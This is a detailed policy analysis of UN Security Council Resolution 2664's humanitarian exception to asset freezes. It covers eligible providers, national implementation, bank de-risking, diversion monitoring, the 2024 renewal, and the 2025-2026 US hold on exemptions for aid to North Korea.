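Suppose an agency can hire a listed trucking company that charges $10,000 and can leave today, or an unlisted one that charges $12,000 and can leave in three weeks. If people are running out of food, the agency has a strong case for hiring the listed company, because the Council permitted what is necessary for timely delivery. If both could leave today, saving $2,000 would be a much weaker reason to hire the listed company. The Council also asked aid organisations to limit the benefits that reach listed people, which is an argument for paying the extra $2,000.

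*Resolution 2664 (2022) and Counterterrorism Measures* (Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh, 2024) quotes a September 2023 report in which the UN Secretary-General described the easiest case. Aid organisations may have to use local vendors with indirect links to sanctioned people "for lack of alternatives". The looser reading would also allow some payments where there is an alternative, but the Council did not specify how much more expensive, slower or more dangerous the alternative has to be before such a payment is allowed.

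The aid organisation, not a committee, first judges whether a payment is necessary, though its bank, its donors or a prosecutor may later disagree. A bank that earns little from the transfer and fears a fine is likely to interpret "necessary" strictly, so the organisation has good reason to record why it chose a particular supplier.

### Who can rely on the exception

The exception supports only the aid work of "providers", the resolution's term for organisations entitled to rely on it. They are:

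- the United Nations, its agencies and other international organisations;
- humanitarian organisations with observer status at the General Assembly, such as the ICRC, and their members;
- NGOs with funding from governments or multilateral bodies that take part in a UN response plan, a UN appeal or one of the "clusters" in which OCHA coordinates aid;
- the employees, grantees, subsidiaries and implementing partners of all these organisations, while they are acting in that role;
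- anyone else that a sanctions committee adds for the sanctions it administers.

A charity that is funded by private donations and works outside the UN's plans is not on the list. It can qualify by becoming a partner of a listed organisation, or a committee can add it. Because committees decide by consensus, one member can block that addition with a hold.

A committee member cannot use a hold to block providers that the Council named. The committees can add providers to the list, but the resolution gives them no power to remove a provider or require one to ask for permission. Crystal points out that providers also don't have to notify a committee before they act.

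In Libya, Resolution 2664 overrides part of an older procedure. A state that wanted to release frozen money belonging to the central bank or certain other Libyan institutions for humanitarian needs had to notify the committee and give it five working days to refuse. The committee accepted in a December 2023 notice that Resolution 2664 prevails where the two conflict.

### Asset freezes and no other sanctions

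The exception applies only to asset freezes, so it does not affect travel bans, arms embargoes or sectoral measures. Chatham House notes that organisations that clear landmines, for example, still need authorisation to import equipment covered by an arms embargo.

Crystal partly defends this limit, arguing that embargoes affect far fewer aid organisations than asset freezes do, so case-by-case permission may still work if the licensing system is clear and efficient. This argument is reasonable for a country where only a few specialists need restricted goods. It is much weaker for North Korea, where the bans cover ordinary aid supplies and one committee member can delay an exemption for months.

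The Council at least considered extending the exception beyond asset freezes. In paragraph 7, it asked the Secretary-General to report within nine months on the humanitarian effects of its other sanctions and to recommend remedies, including more standing exemptions. Sommario (2024), in *Developments within the UN System (2022)*, sees this as a possible sign that the Council intended such an extension. The request also suggests that paragraph 1 did not already cover those other sanctions.

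The most serious dispute about the exception's scope concerns terrorism financing. Resolution 2462 of 2019, which is separate from the sanctions, requires states to criminalize knowingly providing funds for the benefit of terrorists, whatever the purpose. If a charity pays a toll to Al-Shabaab to get a food convoy through, Resolution 2664 exempts the payment from the asset freeze. But a prosecutor might still charge the charity's staff under the law their government passed to comply with Resolution 2462.

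Two parts of the text could support the view that the exception should protect the charity here too. The Council decided that the transactions "are permitted" as well as "not a violation" of asset freezes, and "permitted" would be redundant if it meant only "not a violation". In paragraph 4, the Council gave paragraph 1 priority over any conflicting earlier resolution, without limiting this to resolutions on sanctions.

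On the other side, paragraph 1 mentions only asset freezes. The Council recalled Resolution 2462 in the preamble without changing it, and only urged states to consider how their measures against terrorism financing might affect humanitarian work. Lewis and colleagues conclude that neither the wording nor the drafting history necessarily settles the question. As of March 2024, they knew of no public guidance from the Council, its sanctions committees or its counterterrorism bodies that directly addressed it.

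The narrower reading seems more likely to be right. If "permitted" overrode every conflicting resolution, it would also override the trade bans on North Korea, and the 1718 Committee ruled that out in June 2023. The committee's guidance doesn't bind anyone on terrorism financing, but it shows how the Council members of the time understood the same words. Those members included the United States, which had co-drafted Resolution 2664. A state that wants to protect aid workers from prosecution would be safer writing the exception into its criminal law.

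### Safeguards without prior consent

The Council relied on providers to be careful and on others to report afterwards, instead of requiring permission in advance. It asked providers to use "reasonable efforts" to minimise benefits to listed people, including through better risk management and checks on partners. Crystal describes this as a requirement, but the Council only "requests" it, whereas it "decides" on the exception. The Council also accepted that some money would reach listed people, since it asked providers to minimise such benefits, not to prevent them.

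Paragraph 1 does not make the exception conditional on these efforts. If an armed group stole food from an agency that had failed to guard its warehouse, Resolution 2664 would apparently still protect the agency. The agency might lose its donors, though, and its government could impose stricter rules.

The Emergency Relief Coordinator must brief each relevant committee once a year, starting eleven months after the vote. The briefing covers the aid delivered, any known payments to listed people, diversion, the providers' precautions and obstacles to their work. Providers have up to 60 days to answer the coordinator's requests for information. Lewis and colleagues found from press releases that five committees had received a briefing by mid-January 2024: those for the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen.

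As in Somalia, much of this information comes from organisations that want to keep the exception. They may also have good reasons to be discreet, for example if a report could endanger local staff. ICVA's *UN Security Council Resolution 2664* (2025), a guide from a global network of NGOs, covers the risks that reporting could pose to the network's members.

The sanctions committees must also monitor diversion, with help from their panels of experts, and can ask states about providers under those states' jurisdiction. A committee that discovered a provider diverting aid could alert the Council and the governments that fund the provider, but the resolution does not let the committee suspend that provider's use of the exception.

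The Council also told the committees to issue guidance. The 1718 Committee took almost six months to do so, the Libya committee almost twelve, and the committee for the Democratic Republic of the Congo nearly fifteen. The need for consensus may have slowed the guidance, but the exception had already applied since the day of the vote.

### Future asset freezes and the two-year limit

The exception also applies to every asset freeze that the Council imposes or renews in future, unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise. Aid agencies therefore no longer have to wait for a separate carve-out, as they did in Somalia. A government that wants a freeze without the exception needs nine Council votes and no veto.

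Resolution 2664 replaced the carve-outs for Somalia and Haiti. Providers there no longer have to show that their aid is "urgently needed", and the protection, which used to cover payments, now also covers the banks that process them and the companies that supply goods and services. The Council kept the Afghan carve-out in force, and because it has no list of eligible organisations, a small charity working in Afghanistan outside the UN's plans did not lose its protection.

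The exception for the 1267 regime, which sanctions ISIL and Al-Qaida, was due to expire on 9 December 2024. Crystal warned that the two-year limit would discourage large development projects, which often need long-term investment. Lewis and colleagues feared legal confusion if dozens of states had to undo the exception for one set of sanctions while keeping it for the others. The Council voted unanimously to remove the limit shortly before the exception was due to expire, according to the Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024).

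### Water pumps for North Korea

The 1718 Committee explained what Resolution 2664 meant for North Korea when it updated Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7 on 2 June 2023. Under the new text, published by the UN Security Council, a provider needs no case-by-case exemption from the asset freeze for activities that the resolution permits, but still needs one for anything that another measure prohibits, "including but not limited to sectoral measures". The UN (2023) repeated both points when it announced the update. The committee otherwise kept the main features of its 2020 procedure, including nine-month exemptions and no deadline for its own decisions.

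Suppose a UN agency wants to install 50 water pumps at rural clinics. It buys the pumps from a manufacturer in China and hires a North Korean supplier to transport and install them. The supplier belongs to a listed entity, and the agency has found no other company that can do the work.

The agency is a provider, clean water is a basic human need, and the payment is necessary even on a strict reading because there is no other supplier. The agency can therefore pay the supplier without asking the committee for an exemption from the asset freeze. But the pumps fall under the ban on machinery, which applies no matter who receives them.

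| Part of the project | UN measure | Exemption needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the supplier | Asset freeze | No |
| Processing the payment through a bank | Asset freeze | No |
| Using a banking channel that other UN sanctions prohibit | Financial restrictions | Yes |
| Handing the pumps to the supplier for installation | Asset freeze | No |
| Sending the pumps to North Korea | Machinery ban | Yes |
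| Sending steel pipes for the pumps | Metals ban | Yes |

The pumps are "goods" necessary for aid, so paragraph 1 permits the agency to hand them to the listed entity's company, but it only exempts the agency from the asset freeze. The agency still needs the committee's permission to bring the pumps into the country. If it pays for the installation before it gets that permission, it may have lawfully paid for work that nobody can do.

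A shipment of food or medicine would be simpler because it needs no exemption from the trade bans. The agency could send the goods and pay a listed company to unload them without asking the committee, as long as the payment complied with the financial restrictions. So the resolution does help some aid to North Korea. But the committee was still deciding case by case on machinery, vehicles and metal goods in February 2026, when it approved 17 aid projects, according to To Vima's *UN panel approves sanctions exemptions for North Korea aid*.

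The agency would also disclose the payment in its application for the pumps, since under the guidance applications should include the North Korean parties and the financial transactions. A committee member that disliked the payment to the listed entity's company could not use the asset freeze to stop it, but could place a hold on the pumps.

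## Resolution 2664 in practice since 2023: national laws, banks and the risk of diversion

Resolution 2664 allows the UN agency with the water pumps to pay its supplier, but the money has to pass through a bank, and banks must follow the law of the countries where they operate. Security Council resolutions bind states, and each state writes UN asset freezes into its own law. Its authorities can fine or prosecute a bank that breaks that law, even if the Council has permitted the payment. The carve-out therefore works only once governments have copied it into their own rules and banks trust those rules enough to send the money.

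HLS PILAC (2023), a research programme at Harvard Law School, points out that all UN member states must now permit the transactions that Resolution 2664 covers. According to the Charity & Security Network, the programme's founding director, Naz Modirzadeh, has said that states must also tell their financial sector about the change.

### American, European and British versions

The United States was the first country to act, according to the Sanctions and Security Research Project (2026). On 21 December 2022, twelve days after the vote, the Treasury issued a set of general licences. A general licence is a standing permission under national law, so anyone who meets its terms can rely on it without applying. Global Sanctions' *UN Humanitarian Exemption* lists four categories:

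- the official business of the US government;
- the official business of bodies such as the UN and the Red Cross;
- NGO work such as disaster relief, health care and education;
- the supply of farm goods, medicine and medical devices for non-commercial use.

The licences went further than the Council required. In *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*, a paper for the International Peace Institute, Debarre (2024) notes that they apply across most American sanctions, including those on Hamas and on the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. These are autonomous sanctions, which a government imposes without the UN, so neither the Council nor its committees had any say in this.

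The European Union added the humanitarian exception to six sets of UN sanctions in February 2023 and to eight more in March, then began adding it to its autonomous sanctions. By November 2024, Debarre found, 34 of the EU's 41 sanctions regimes had a humanitarian exception, and 31 of these repeated the resolution's wording exactly. Identical wording lets a bank apply one test to a payment that falls under both UN and EU sanctions. However, when the EU added the exception to its own terrorism sanctions in February 2024, it limited the exception to twelve months.

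Britain implemented the resolution on time but only in part. Its regulations of 9 February 2023 covered UN sanctions, and in September 2024 the government confirmed that the exception applied to seven UN regimes and twelve that mix UN and British measures. As of November 2024 it had not introduced a similar exception across the sanctions that Britain imposes alone. It handled some cases separately, for example by issuing a licence in November 2023 for humanitarian work in Israel, the Occupied Palestinian Territories and Lebanon. A charity that banks in London could therefore rely on a standing exception in one country but need a licence in another.

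| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measures | 21 December 2022 | February 2023 | 9 February 2023 |
| Legal form | General licences | Amendments to each regime | One set of amending regulations |
| UN sanctions | Covered by the licences | 14 regimes by the end of March 2023 | 7 UN regimes and 12 mixed ones |
| Autonomous sanctions | Exceptions in most | Exceptions in most | No general exception by November 2024 |

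It is harder to tell how far the exception has spread beyond these three. In March 2024 Lewis and colleagues wrote that dozens of states had implemented it. Their annex covers the EU, Canada, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, which account for 31 of the UN's 193 members. Almost two years later, the Sanctions and Security Research Project still said only that other states "have started to join" the United States. According to Debarre, many countries in the Global South have no national law for implementing UN sanctions, so the exception's status there is unclear. A bank in such a country may have no domestic legal text to show a foreign partner worried about sanctions.

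By November 2024, sanctions committees had also issued guidance on the exception for only six of the fourteen UN regimes. The other eight included those for Yemen, Sudan, the Taliban in Afghanistan, and ISIL and Al-Qaida, where aid organisations often have to deal with listed people.

### Why banks refuse lawful transfers

Banks often turn away aid organisations even when the law allows the payment. This is called de-risking, which the UN Secretary-General defined as avoiding a risk instead of managing it. A transfer to Yemen earns a bank a small fee but requires a lot of checking, and a mistake could bring a large fine or bad publicity. The money also tends to pass through several banks, any of which can stop it.

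In some cases, banks and money-transfer companies have agreed to handle aid payments once they understood that an exception made them legal. Debarre reports that one organisation in Yemen got blocked payments released quickly by explaining the exceptions to the bank's head of compliance, and that money-transfer companies in Libya and north-west Syria began to accept aid organisations they had previously refused. But a bank can understand the exception and still decide that the business isn't worthwhile.

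Financial-sector representatives consulted by the Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid organisation, wanted the same broad exception in every set of sanctions, in simple language, and a matching one in counterterrorism law. The last request reflects the unresolved conflict between sanctions exceptions and laws against terrorism financing, which gives banks reason to hesitate even over payments that the asset freeze no longer prohibits.

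Debarre suggests that governments could reduce the penalties for accidental breaches and give banks "letters of comfort", which promise not to pursue them for handling certain aid payments. Governments could also pay banks to keep humanitarian channels open. Banks, aid organisations and officials already meet in working groups in Britain, the United States, France, Norway and the Netherlands. These groups may clear up misunderstandings, but they don't change how much banks earn from transfers to countries such as Yemen.

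### A fall of 40 per cent and a rise of 300

The most widely quoted measure of the resolution's effect comes from a single charity, the Norwegian Refugee Council, which found that banks investigated 40 per cent fewer of its payments in the months after the vote. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a 40 per cent decrease in de-risking within nine months.

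By November 2023, however, the same charity was reporting that de-risking had risen by 300 per cent, according to Debarre. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the first counts investigations and the second refers more loosely to "de-risking practices". If they do, and the rise started from the lower level, 100 investigations would have fallen to 60 and then climbed to 240. Debarre attributes the rise to the "external environment" and the practices of some correspondent banks, the banks that pass money between countries. The war in Gaza, which had begun the month before, may have been part of that environment.

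Debarre gives no payment totals for either figure and no comparison with other charities. But the figures show that conditions at the banks can change sharply within a year under the same law, so the early fall is weak evidence that the resolution caused a lasting improvement. IPI Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023) similarly noted that it had been hard to prove how much damage any one set of sanctions did, and that it was just as hard to credit an improvement to the carve-out alone.

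In September 2023, nine months after the resolution was adopted, the Secretary-General concluded that it was "too early to determine the impact", a more cautious view than that of the resolution's supporters (United Nations, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2664 (2022)*, 2023). He reached this conclusion although some organisations had told UN officials that donors had become more flexible and that international banks were easier to use. The report drew on information from the UN's humanitarian and political departments, consultations with aid agencies and sanctions experts, and academic research.

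The same report described harm from other UN sanctions, such as slow approvals for mine-clearance equipment under arms embargoes. But it did not recommend a specific new standing exemption for such equipment or for the goods banned in North Korea. The Secretary-General asked states to put the existing exception into law faster and suggested that the Council "may need" to adjust the exception's design and scope.

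### What aid workers describe

Debarre's paper of November 2024 has the richest account of what changed on the ground. It draws on roundtables and interviews with aid workers, officials and people in the private sector. The Irish government, which had co-written the resolution, paid for the publication, and Debarre was arguing for the Council to renew the exception for the 1267 regime. Even so, many of the examples are specific:

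- In Yemen, organisations could supply medical and mine-clearance equipment to institutions under listed groups, and one found it easier to hire medicine suppliers and transporters.
- In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, they could support clinics in areas held by the M23, a listed rebel group, and move medicine across the front line.
- In the Sahel, one organisation signed a funding agreement that it said would have been unthinkable without the exception.
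- Some development donors stopped insisting that organisations check the people receiving aid against sanctions lists.

These accounts are good evidence that the exception removed obstacles in particular places, but they don't show how common the improvements were. Organisations that had gained from the resolution also had more reason to describe its benefits in the months before a renewal vote. Some of the same sources reported continuing trouble with donors and banks. In Afghanistan, aid organisations still struggled to make international transfers, despite a standing exception since 2021.

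Somalia's experience suggests that Resolution 2664 may take years to have its full effect. The Secretary-General reported that the 2010 exception for Somalia led to talks between governments, banks and aid organisations, and that these talks freed, within days, some payments that had been stuck for weeks. Yet one organisation told Debarre's roundtable in June 2024 that the exception had only recently changed people's behaviour as intended. The two accounts are compatible because it is easier to release a particular payment than to change how a bank treats later ones.

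More recent assessments have added few new figures. In January 2026, the Sanctions and Security Research Project called the resolution a landmark and an inspiration for other reforms. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF, a network of non-profits that follows international rules on terrorism financing, cites a study as evidence that inconsistent application, especially by financial institutions, still created significant barriers to aid.

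Nobody has yet measured what share of lawful aid transfers banks refuse or how many more people received help because of the resolution. A study could answer the first question by using the records of banks and large charities to count the payments sent, delayed and refused in each country before and after December 2022. Afghanistan would be a useful comparison because its exception was a year old by then. If refusals fell in Yemen but not in Afghanistan, the resolution would be a more likely cause than a general change in the banks' attitude.

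### Looking for diversion

India and others had feared that the exception would let terrorists divert aid. By late 2024, according to Debarre, aid organisations, states and UN sanctions experts had all reported no evidence that it had caused diversion or significantly increased "incidental benefits". Debarre uses that term for the unavoidable costs of working in an area, such as the taxes and utility bills an organisation pays to a ministry under a listed minister. The exception permits these payments, but theft by an armed group still counts as diversion.

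Some of the evidence comes from the Emergency Relief Coordinator's required yearly briefings to the sanctions committees. The UN published no findings after the first briefing on Sudan, in November 2023, but gave slightly more detail a year later. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Sanctions Committee Concerning Sudan Receives Briefing* (2024), OCHA had received no report that listed people had benefited from payments or diverted aid, but it did not rule out that they had benefited indirectly from "existing incidents of aid diversion". So aid was being diverted in Sudan, and OCHA could not say who had received all of it.

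Briefings on South Sudan and the Central African Republic that month also recorded no reports of payments that benefited listed people, though such payments could have gone unreported. According to the IASC, a forum of UN agencies and other large aid organisations, OCHA's country offices collect the information in consultation with the organisations delivering the aid.

The Monitoring Team for the 1267 regime is more independent. The asset-freeze sections of its reports of July 2024 (United Nations, 2024) and July 2025 (UN Security Council, 2025) mention no diversion under the exception. They deal mainly with requests for individual exemptions, most of them for listed people's basic living expenses. The absence of reported diversion is only mildly reassuring, because the team depends on what governments tell it. In the first half of 2024 no state sent it any information about frozen assets,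 and a shortage of money restricted its travel.

Debarre writes that the aid sector used to have a "don't ask, don't tell" culture about benefits to listed groups, because admitting to a payment could mean admitting to a breach. Payments covered by the exception are now lawful, so organisations can discuss them with donors and banks. If reports of these payments increase, the reason may be more candour rather than more payments. This openness also makes the absence of reports since 2022 somewhat more meaningful than it would have been before, at least for covered payments.

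Legal protection for aid organisations may even reduce what armed groups receive. The Secretary-General argued that organisations need to deal directly with listed groups to refuse their demands, and that they have often refused. For example, they have turned down exorbitant "visa entry taxes" for foreign staff, and talks have often ended new demands for payment at checkpoints. Some governments' no-contact policies make such talks impossible. The argument is plausible, but the Secretary-General did not estimate how much money these refusals saved.

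### The vote of December 2024

On 21 November 2024, less than three weeks before the exception for the 1267 regime was due to expire, the United States and Switzerland proposed extending it indefinitely, and most members agreed. Russia wanted to extend it by only two years and to add stronger language on monitoring, diversion and unilateral sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution Extending the Application of Resolution 2664* (2024).

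The two authors added passages from Resolution 2664 to their second draft, but Russia objected again. In the third draft they kept the extension indefinite but met some of Russia's other concerns. The new text mentioned reports that ISIL and Al-Qaida had used non-profit organisations as fronts to move money. It asked providers to make reasonable efforts to "eliminate or in any event minimize" benefits to listed people, whereas Resolution 2664 had asked only that they minimise them. The Coordinator's briefings were also to cover the effect on people receiving aid, and France had a line added asking for the briefings to be regular. Nobody objected to this draft, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 6 December as Resolution 2761.

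Russia made a large concession to get this wording, since another two-year limit would have let it veto a renewal in December 2026. The phrase "in any event minimize" leaves the duty close to what it was, although the Global Observatory expects the new language to lead to more spending on data collection and risk management.

The vote was unanimous partly because the Council's membership had changed. India, the only state to abstain in 2022, had left, as had Kenya, another of the five sceptics. China and France had both been doubtful in 2022 and now voted in favour, so some opinions probably changed too.

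According to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting, the American representative said there was "no concrete evidence of significant aid diversion" to sanctioned groups. That wording allows for small or unproven cases. Russia's Anna Evstigneeva asked for strict control of aid suppliers and mentioned Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a listed group that was then advancing in Syria.

Within days HTS had overthrown the Syrian government, and people on the UN list were soon running a state, as they had in Afghanistan in 2021. This time aid organisations already had their exception, but by July 2025 the Monitoring Team had noted questions from governments about support for the new authorities, including possible salary payments to government employees. Resolution 2664 protects the work of specified kinds of aid provider, and these do not include a foreign government that pays another government's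 wages.

### The asset freezes on Iran

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 after France, Germany and Britain accused it of violating the 2015 nuclear agreement. The restored measures include asset freezes on Iranian individuals and companies, according to *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (Nichols, 2025). The resolutions that imposed them date from 2006 to 2010, long before Resolution 2664 created the humanitarian carve-out.

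AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025) reported the UN's announcement that these resolutions applied again "in the same manner" as before 20 July 2015. Read literally, this could mean that the freezes came back without a humanitarian exception, because they had no standing one in 2015.

The stronger reading is that Resolution 2664 covers the restored asset freezes on Iran. Paragraph 1 applies to asset freezes imposed by the Council or its committees and does not list countries, and Debarre describes it as covering all current and future UN regimes. The Council also gave paragraph 1 priority over any earlier resolution that conflicts with it, and all the Iran resolutions are earlier. Restoring their text did not repeal a rule the Council had adopted in the meantime.

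This conclusion rests on the wording of the resolutions. A cautious bank may want something more explicit, but the six sets of committee guidance from 2023 and 2024 concern other countries and groups. European banks may be in a better position if the EU, which added the exception to its Iran sanctions in March 2023, kept it when the UN measures returned. The exception would cover only the asset freezes, so a hospital project that needed equipment with possible nuclear or missile uses would still face the restored trade restrictions.

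### Do unilateral sanctions undo the benefit?

Russia and China voted for Resolution 2761 but repeated their 2022 complaint that sanctions imposed outside the UN harm aid. China's Geng Shuang called the status quo unacceptable. A UN Special Rapporteur had raised a similar concern in a 2023 report, warning that fear of penalties often obstructs lawful transactions.

The complaint had become a less accurate description of the law since 2022. The United States and the EU had by then put humanitarian exceptions into most of their autonomous sanctions, although no UN resolution required this. In January 2024, the United States also announced its sanctions on the Houthis thirty days before they took effect, so that it could put exceptions in place and explain them to shipping companies, banks and aid organisations.

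It still holds as a description of how companies behave. The rise in de-risking that the Norwegian Refugee Council reported came after the American and European exceptions were in place. National exceptions are also less secure than the Security Council's, because the government that grants one can withdraw it or let it expire. Britain still had no general exception in its autonomous sanctions almost two years after the vote on Resolution 2664.

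As in 2022, neither Russia nor China offered figures to support the complaint. The Council shares the responsibility at least in North Korea, where the Secretary-General partly blamed the lack of a banking channel on the Council's own 2016 ban on correspondent banking with North Korean institutions. Resolution 2664 left that ban in place.

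## The hold on aid to North Korea in 2025 and its release in 2026

Aid organisations still need the 1718 Committee's approval to send most equipment to North Korea, because Resolution 2664 left the trade bans on it in place. In 2025 the United States held up requests for exemptions in the committee, and approvals almost stopped. The committee then approved 17 projects on a single day in February 2026.

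### From ten approvals to one

38 North's *The Case for Enabling Nongovernmental Engagement with North Korea* counts ten approvals of exemption requests in 2024 and one in 2025. Ten was slightly more than the average of about seven a year between February 2022 and 1 April 2024, when the committee's total approvals rose from 85 to 101, according to the UN Security Council.

At the end of January 2025, NK News' *FAO and UNICEF win sanctions exemptions to deliver $163K in aid* (2025) reported that UNICEF and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had received exemptions for $163,000 of aid, valid until December 2025. With the usual nine-month term, the exemptions would have started in March, after the article appeared, so the committee probably granted them for a year in December 2024. That would put them in the 2024 count.

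A hold is especially damaging to projects that are already running. Many last much longer than nine months, so the organisations behind them keep asking for extensions. Christian Friends of Korea, a charity that helps tuberculosis and hepatitis patients, first received its exemption in August 2019, and the committee had extended it to December 2024. Organisations must request an extension at least ten working days before the exemption expires. That is enough time if every member stays silent for five working days. But if a charity applies on the last permitted day and one member places a six-month hold, the exemption lapses two weeks later and the charity has no permission for more than five months.

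### Did the hold begin in spring or in July?

Published accounts give different starting dates. A diplomatic source told Reuters that the 17 requests had been pending since the first half of 2025, as Kim reported in *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea*. The Asia Business Daily's *UN Grants Sanctions Exemptions for Some Projects on North Korea* put the wait at about nine months, which points to early May. But aid organisations that met in November 2025 said the process had been on hold since July, according to the National Committee on North Korea's *2025 Humanitarian and Development Conference Report*. (The committee is an American non-governmental group that promotes engagement with the country.)

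Both accounts can be true if the diplomat counted from when the requests arrived and the aid organisations counted from when everything stopped. In spring, a charity might have taken a delay for ordinary slowness. The committee had no agreed chair until May, which may also have slowed some requests, but this cannot explain the whole delay because the committee approved the 17 projects when it again had no chair.

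The aid organisations also expected new applications to wait until at least January 2026, and possibly through March. Whoever supplied those dates was probably counting from a formal hold at the beginning of July. The committee normally limits a hold to six months, which would have ended in early January, and a three-month extension would have lasted until the end of March.

Holds on older requests may have started sooner. If the United States placed the first ones in early May, they would have reached the nine-month limit in early February, when the committee approved the projects. Washington may therefore have faced an imminent choice between rejecting some requests and letting them pass. This is only an inference from the dates, and the 17 requests probably did not all arrive together.

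### Seventeen projects on one day

The committee unanimously approved the exemptions on 5 February 2026. Eight of the projects belonged to international organisations such as WHO, UNICEF and the FAO. Five were South Korean, three run by Gyeonggi Province and two by private organisations. Groups based in the United States and other countries ran the remaining four.

Kim's Reuters report described the decision as a way for "fresh" aid to reach North Korea. But according to The Asia Business Daily, the committee was only extending exemptions that all 17 projects had received before.

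The members had thus already approved every project at least once, so American officials probably had not spent nine months checking unfamiliar goods for military uses. A renewal may need another review if the applicant has changed its list of goods, but 17 separate reviews are unlikely to have ended on the same day. The hold looks much more like a general policy towards North Korea than a judgement on each project.

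### Why the United States held the requests, and why it stopped

The United States does not appear to have explained the hold publicly. At first the claim that it was responsible came largely from anonymous sources, including diplomats in Seoul who spoke to the news agency AFP (Dhaka Tribune's *UN to give sanction exemptions on North Korea aid projects* (2026)). In June 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, said on the record that the United States had lifted its hold on 17 requests in February (RIA Novosti's *МИД приветствовал снятие блока США на ряд проектов по гумсодействию КНДР* (2026)). Russia sits on the committee, so Alimov was in a position to know, though his government had an interest in blaming the United States. The anonymous sources agree with him, and nobody seems to have offered a different account.

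The reasons for the release are less certain. An unnamed official at South Korea's foreign ministry told AFP that Seoul had made "various efforts" to get aid to the North. The South Korean newspaper DongA Ilbo reported that President Trump had personally approved the decision, and Reuters repeated this without naming a source. Particle.news' *UN Panel Clears 17 Humanitarian Waivers for North Korea After Seoul–Washington Push*, an automated news summary, adds, also without giving a source, that the United States acted at Seoul's request after talks between the two countries' foreign ministers, Cho Hyun and Marco Rubio.

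As for the motive, AFP cited reports that both governments hoped to use Trump's planned visit to China in April to restart talks with North Korea. Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University, one of the few people to comment by name, said Trump would benefit politically from meeting Kim Jong Un even if nothing came of it, but did not claim to know why the hold had ended.

These accounts are compatible, since South Korea could have asked for the release and Trump could have agreed in the hope of a meeting. They also leave open a simpler explanation, that the holds were running out. If the release was meant to restart talks, it had not done so by June 2026, when North Korea still had no dialogue with either South Korea or the United States.

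### An approval that North Korea refused

In May 2026 the committee approved a request from the South Korean government to equip Kangdong County Hospital in Pyongyang. The government had not yet asked North Korea whether it wanted the equipment. An official called this a "ready to go" approach, in which South Korea would arrange the sanctions exemption and funding first so that it could deliver as soon as North Korea agreed (IANS's *Ready to provide medical equipment to hospital in North Korea if asked* (2026)).

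The plan covered 1,431 items, from stethoscopes to X-ray machines and ventilators, at a cost of $6.75 million. By September the South Korean ministry in charge had not yet chosen the manufacturers or models, according to Sputnik's *韩媒：韩国推进对朝医疗援助，拟提供1431件医疗物资* (2026), which relayed a Yonhap news agency report. Under the 1718 Committee's guidance, applicants should provide these details only where possible, so the approval was within the rules. The approval suggests that members can accept an incomplete application when they want a project to go ahead.

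Some opposition lawmakers in Seoul worried about diversion. Park Choong-kwon pointed out that the body overseeing North Korea's arms industry is also in Kangdong, and said that some of the equipment could help develop or produce chemical and biological weapons. The unification minister, Chung Dong-young, replied that criticism of the North's nuclear and military policy should not be tied to the treatment of sick people. He did not address the risk of diversion, but all fifteen members of the committee had already accepted it.

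On 8 October Kim Yo Jong, a senior party official and the sister of Kim Jong Un, said the equipment "cannot enter our territory". She objected that South Korea's request for the exemption had mentioned a lack of medicines and worsening public health in the North, which she called an insult to the state (Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official rebuffs Seoul's medical aid offer as "grave provocation"* (2026)). A day later she rejected the offer again and linked it to South Korean accusations over a landmine that had injured three of the South's soldiers on 21 September (The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister again pushes back against Seoul's medical aid offer* (2026)). North Korea denies responsibility for the blast.

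Applicants have to describe the recipients and give reasons for their request, and Pyongyang complained about the reasons Seoul gave. Under a standing exception, Seoul would not have had to submit any. That probably would not have changed Pyongyang's answer, because Kim Yo Jong also said that North Korea had no need to deal with the South at all. If the exemption has the usual nine-month term, it will expire in February 2027, and Seoul will then need the consent of all fifteen members again.

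### The American licence that charities had to clear in advance

On 18 September 2026 the committee granted IGNIS Community, the charity that built the children's rehabilitation centre in Pyongyang, an exemption to send medical equipment. This was the first humanitarian exemption the committee had confirmed in four months (Reddy, 2026, *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children*). There may have been few requests in that time, so the gap does not necessarily mean that a member had placed new holds.

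IGNIS is an American organisation, so it must also comply with American sanctions. In February 2024 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers those sanctions, widened the general licence for charities working in North Korea. OFAC's *North Korea Sanctions Regulations* (2024) authorise relief, health care, clean water projects and some schooling, but not lessons in mathematics, science or computer programming. Charities may pay ordinary taxes and utility bills to the North Korean government, and American banks may process their transfers.

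A general licence is normally a standing permission, but this one has a condition:

1. At least 30 days before starting work, the charity must send a report to the State Department.
2. The report must include the 1718 Committee's approval, a copy of the request to the committee, or a detailed explanation of why the work does not need an exemption.
3. The State Department then has two weeks to tell the charity that it may not rely on the licence. If the department stays silent, the charity can go ahead.

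The rule does not list grounds for refusal or require the department to give reasons. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that has worked with North Korean partners for four decades, submitted a report and received a refusal without explanation, according to 38 North. The requirement to report in advance had turned a standing permission back into case-by-case approval.

In practice the licence now resembles the committee's no-objection procedure. The State Department has to act faster than a committee member that has placed a hold, but it decides alone, and a charity that it turns away has to apply to OFAC for an individual licence. An American charity therefore depends on the US government both for the committee's approval and to use the licence.

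A charity can have trouble with banks even if the department has not refused it. Participants told the National Committee on North Korea that banks want written proof of approval, which the government does not issue. They asked for letters of approval or denial, reasoning that even a denial would clarify their status.

38 North proposes that charities report after their work instead of before it, as they already do under American licences for Syria, Iran and Afghanistan. The State Department could then no longer stop a risky project in advance. This would matter less for equipment, because the UN trade bans would still apply and most American goods would still need an export licence from the Commerce Department.

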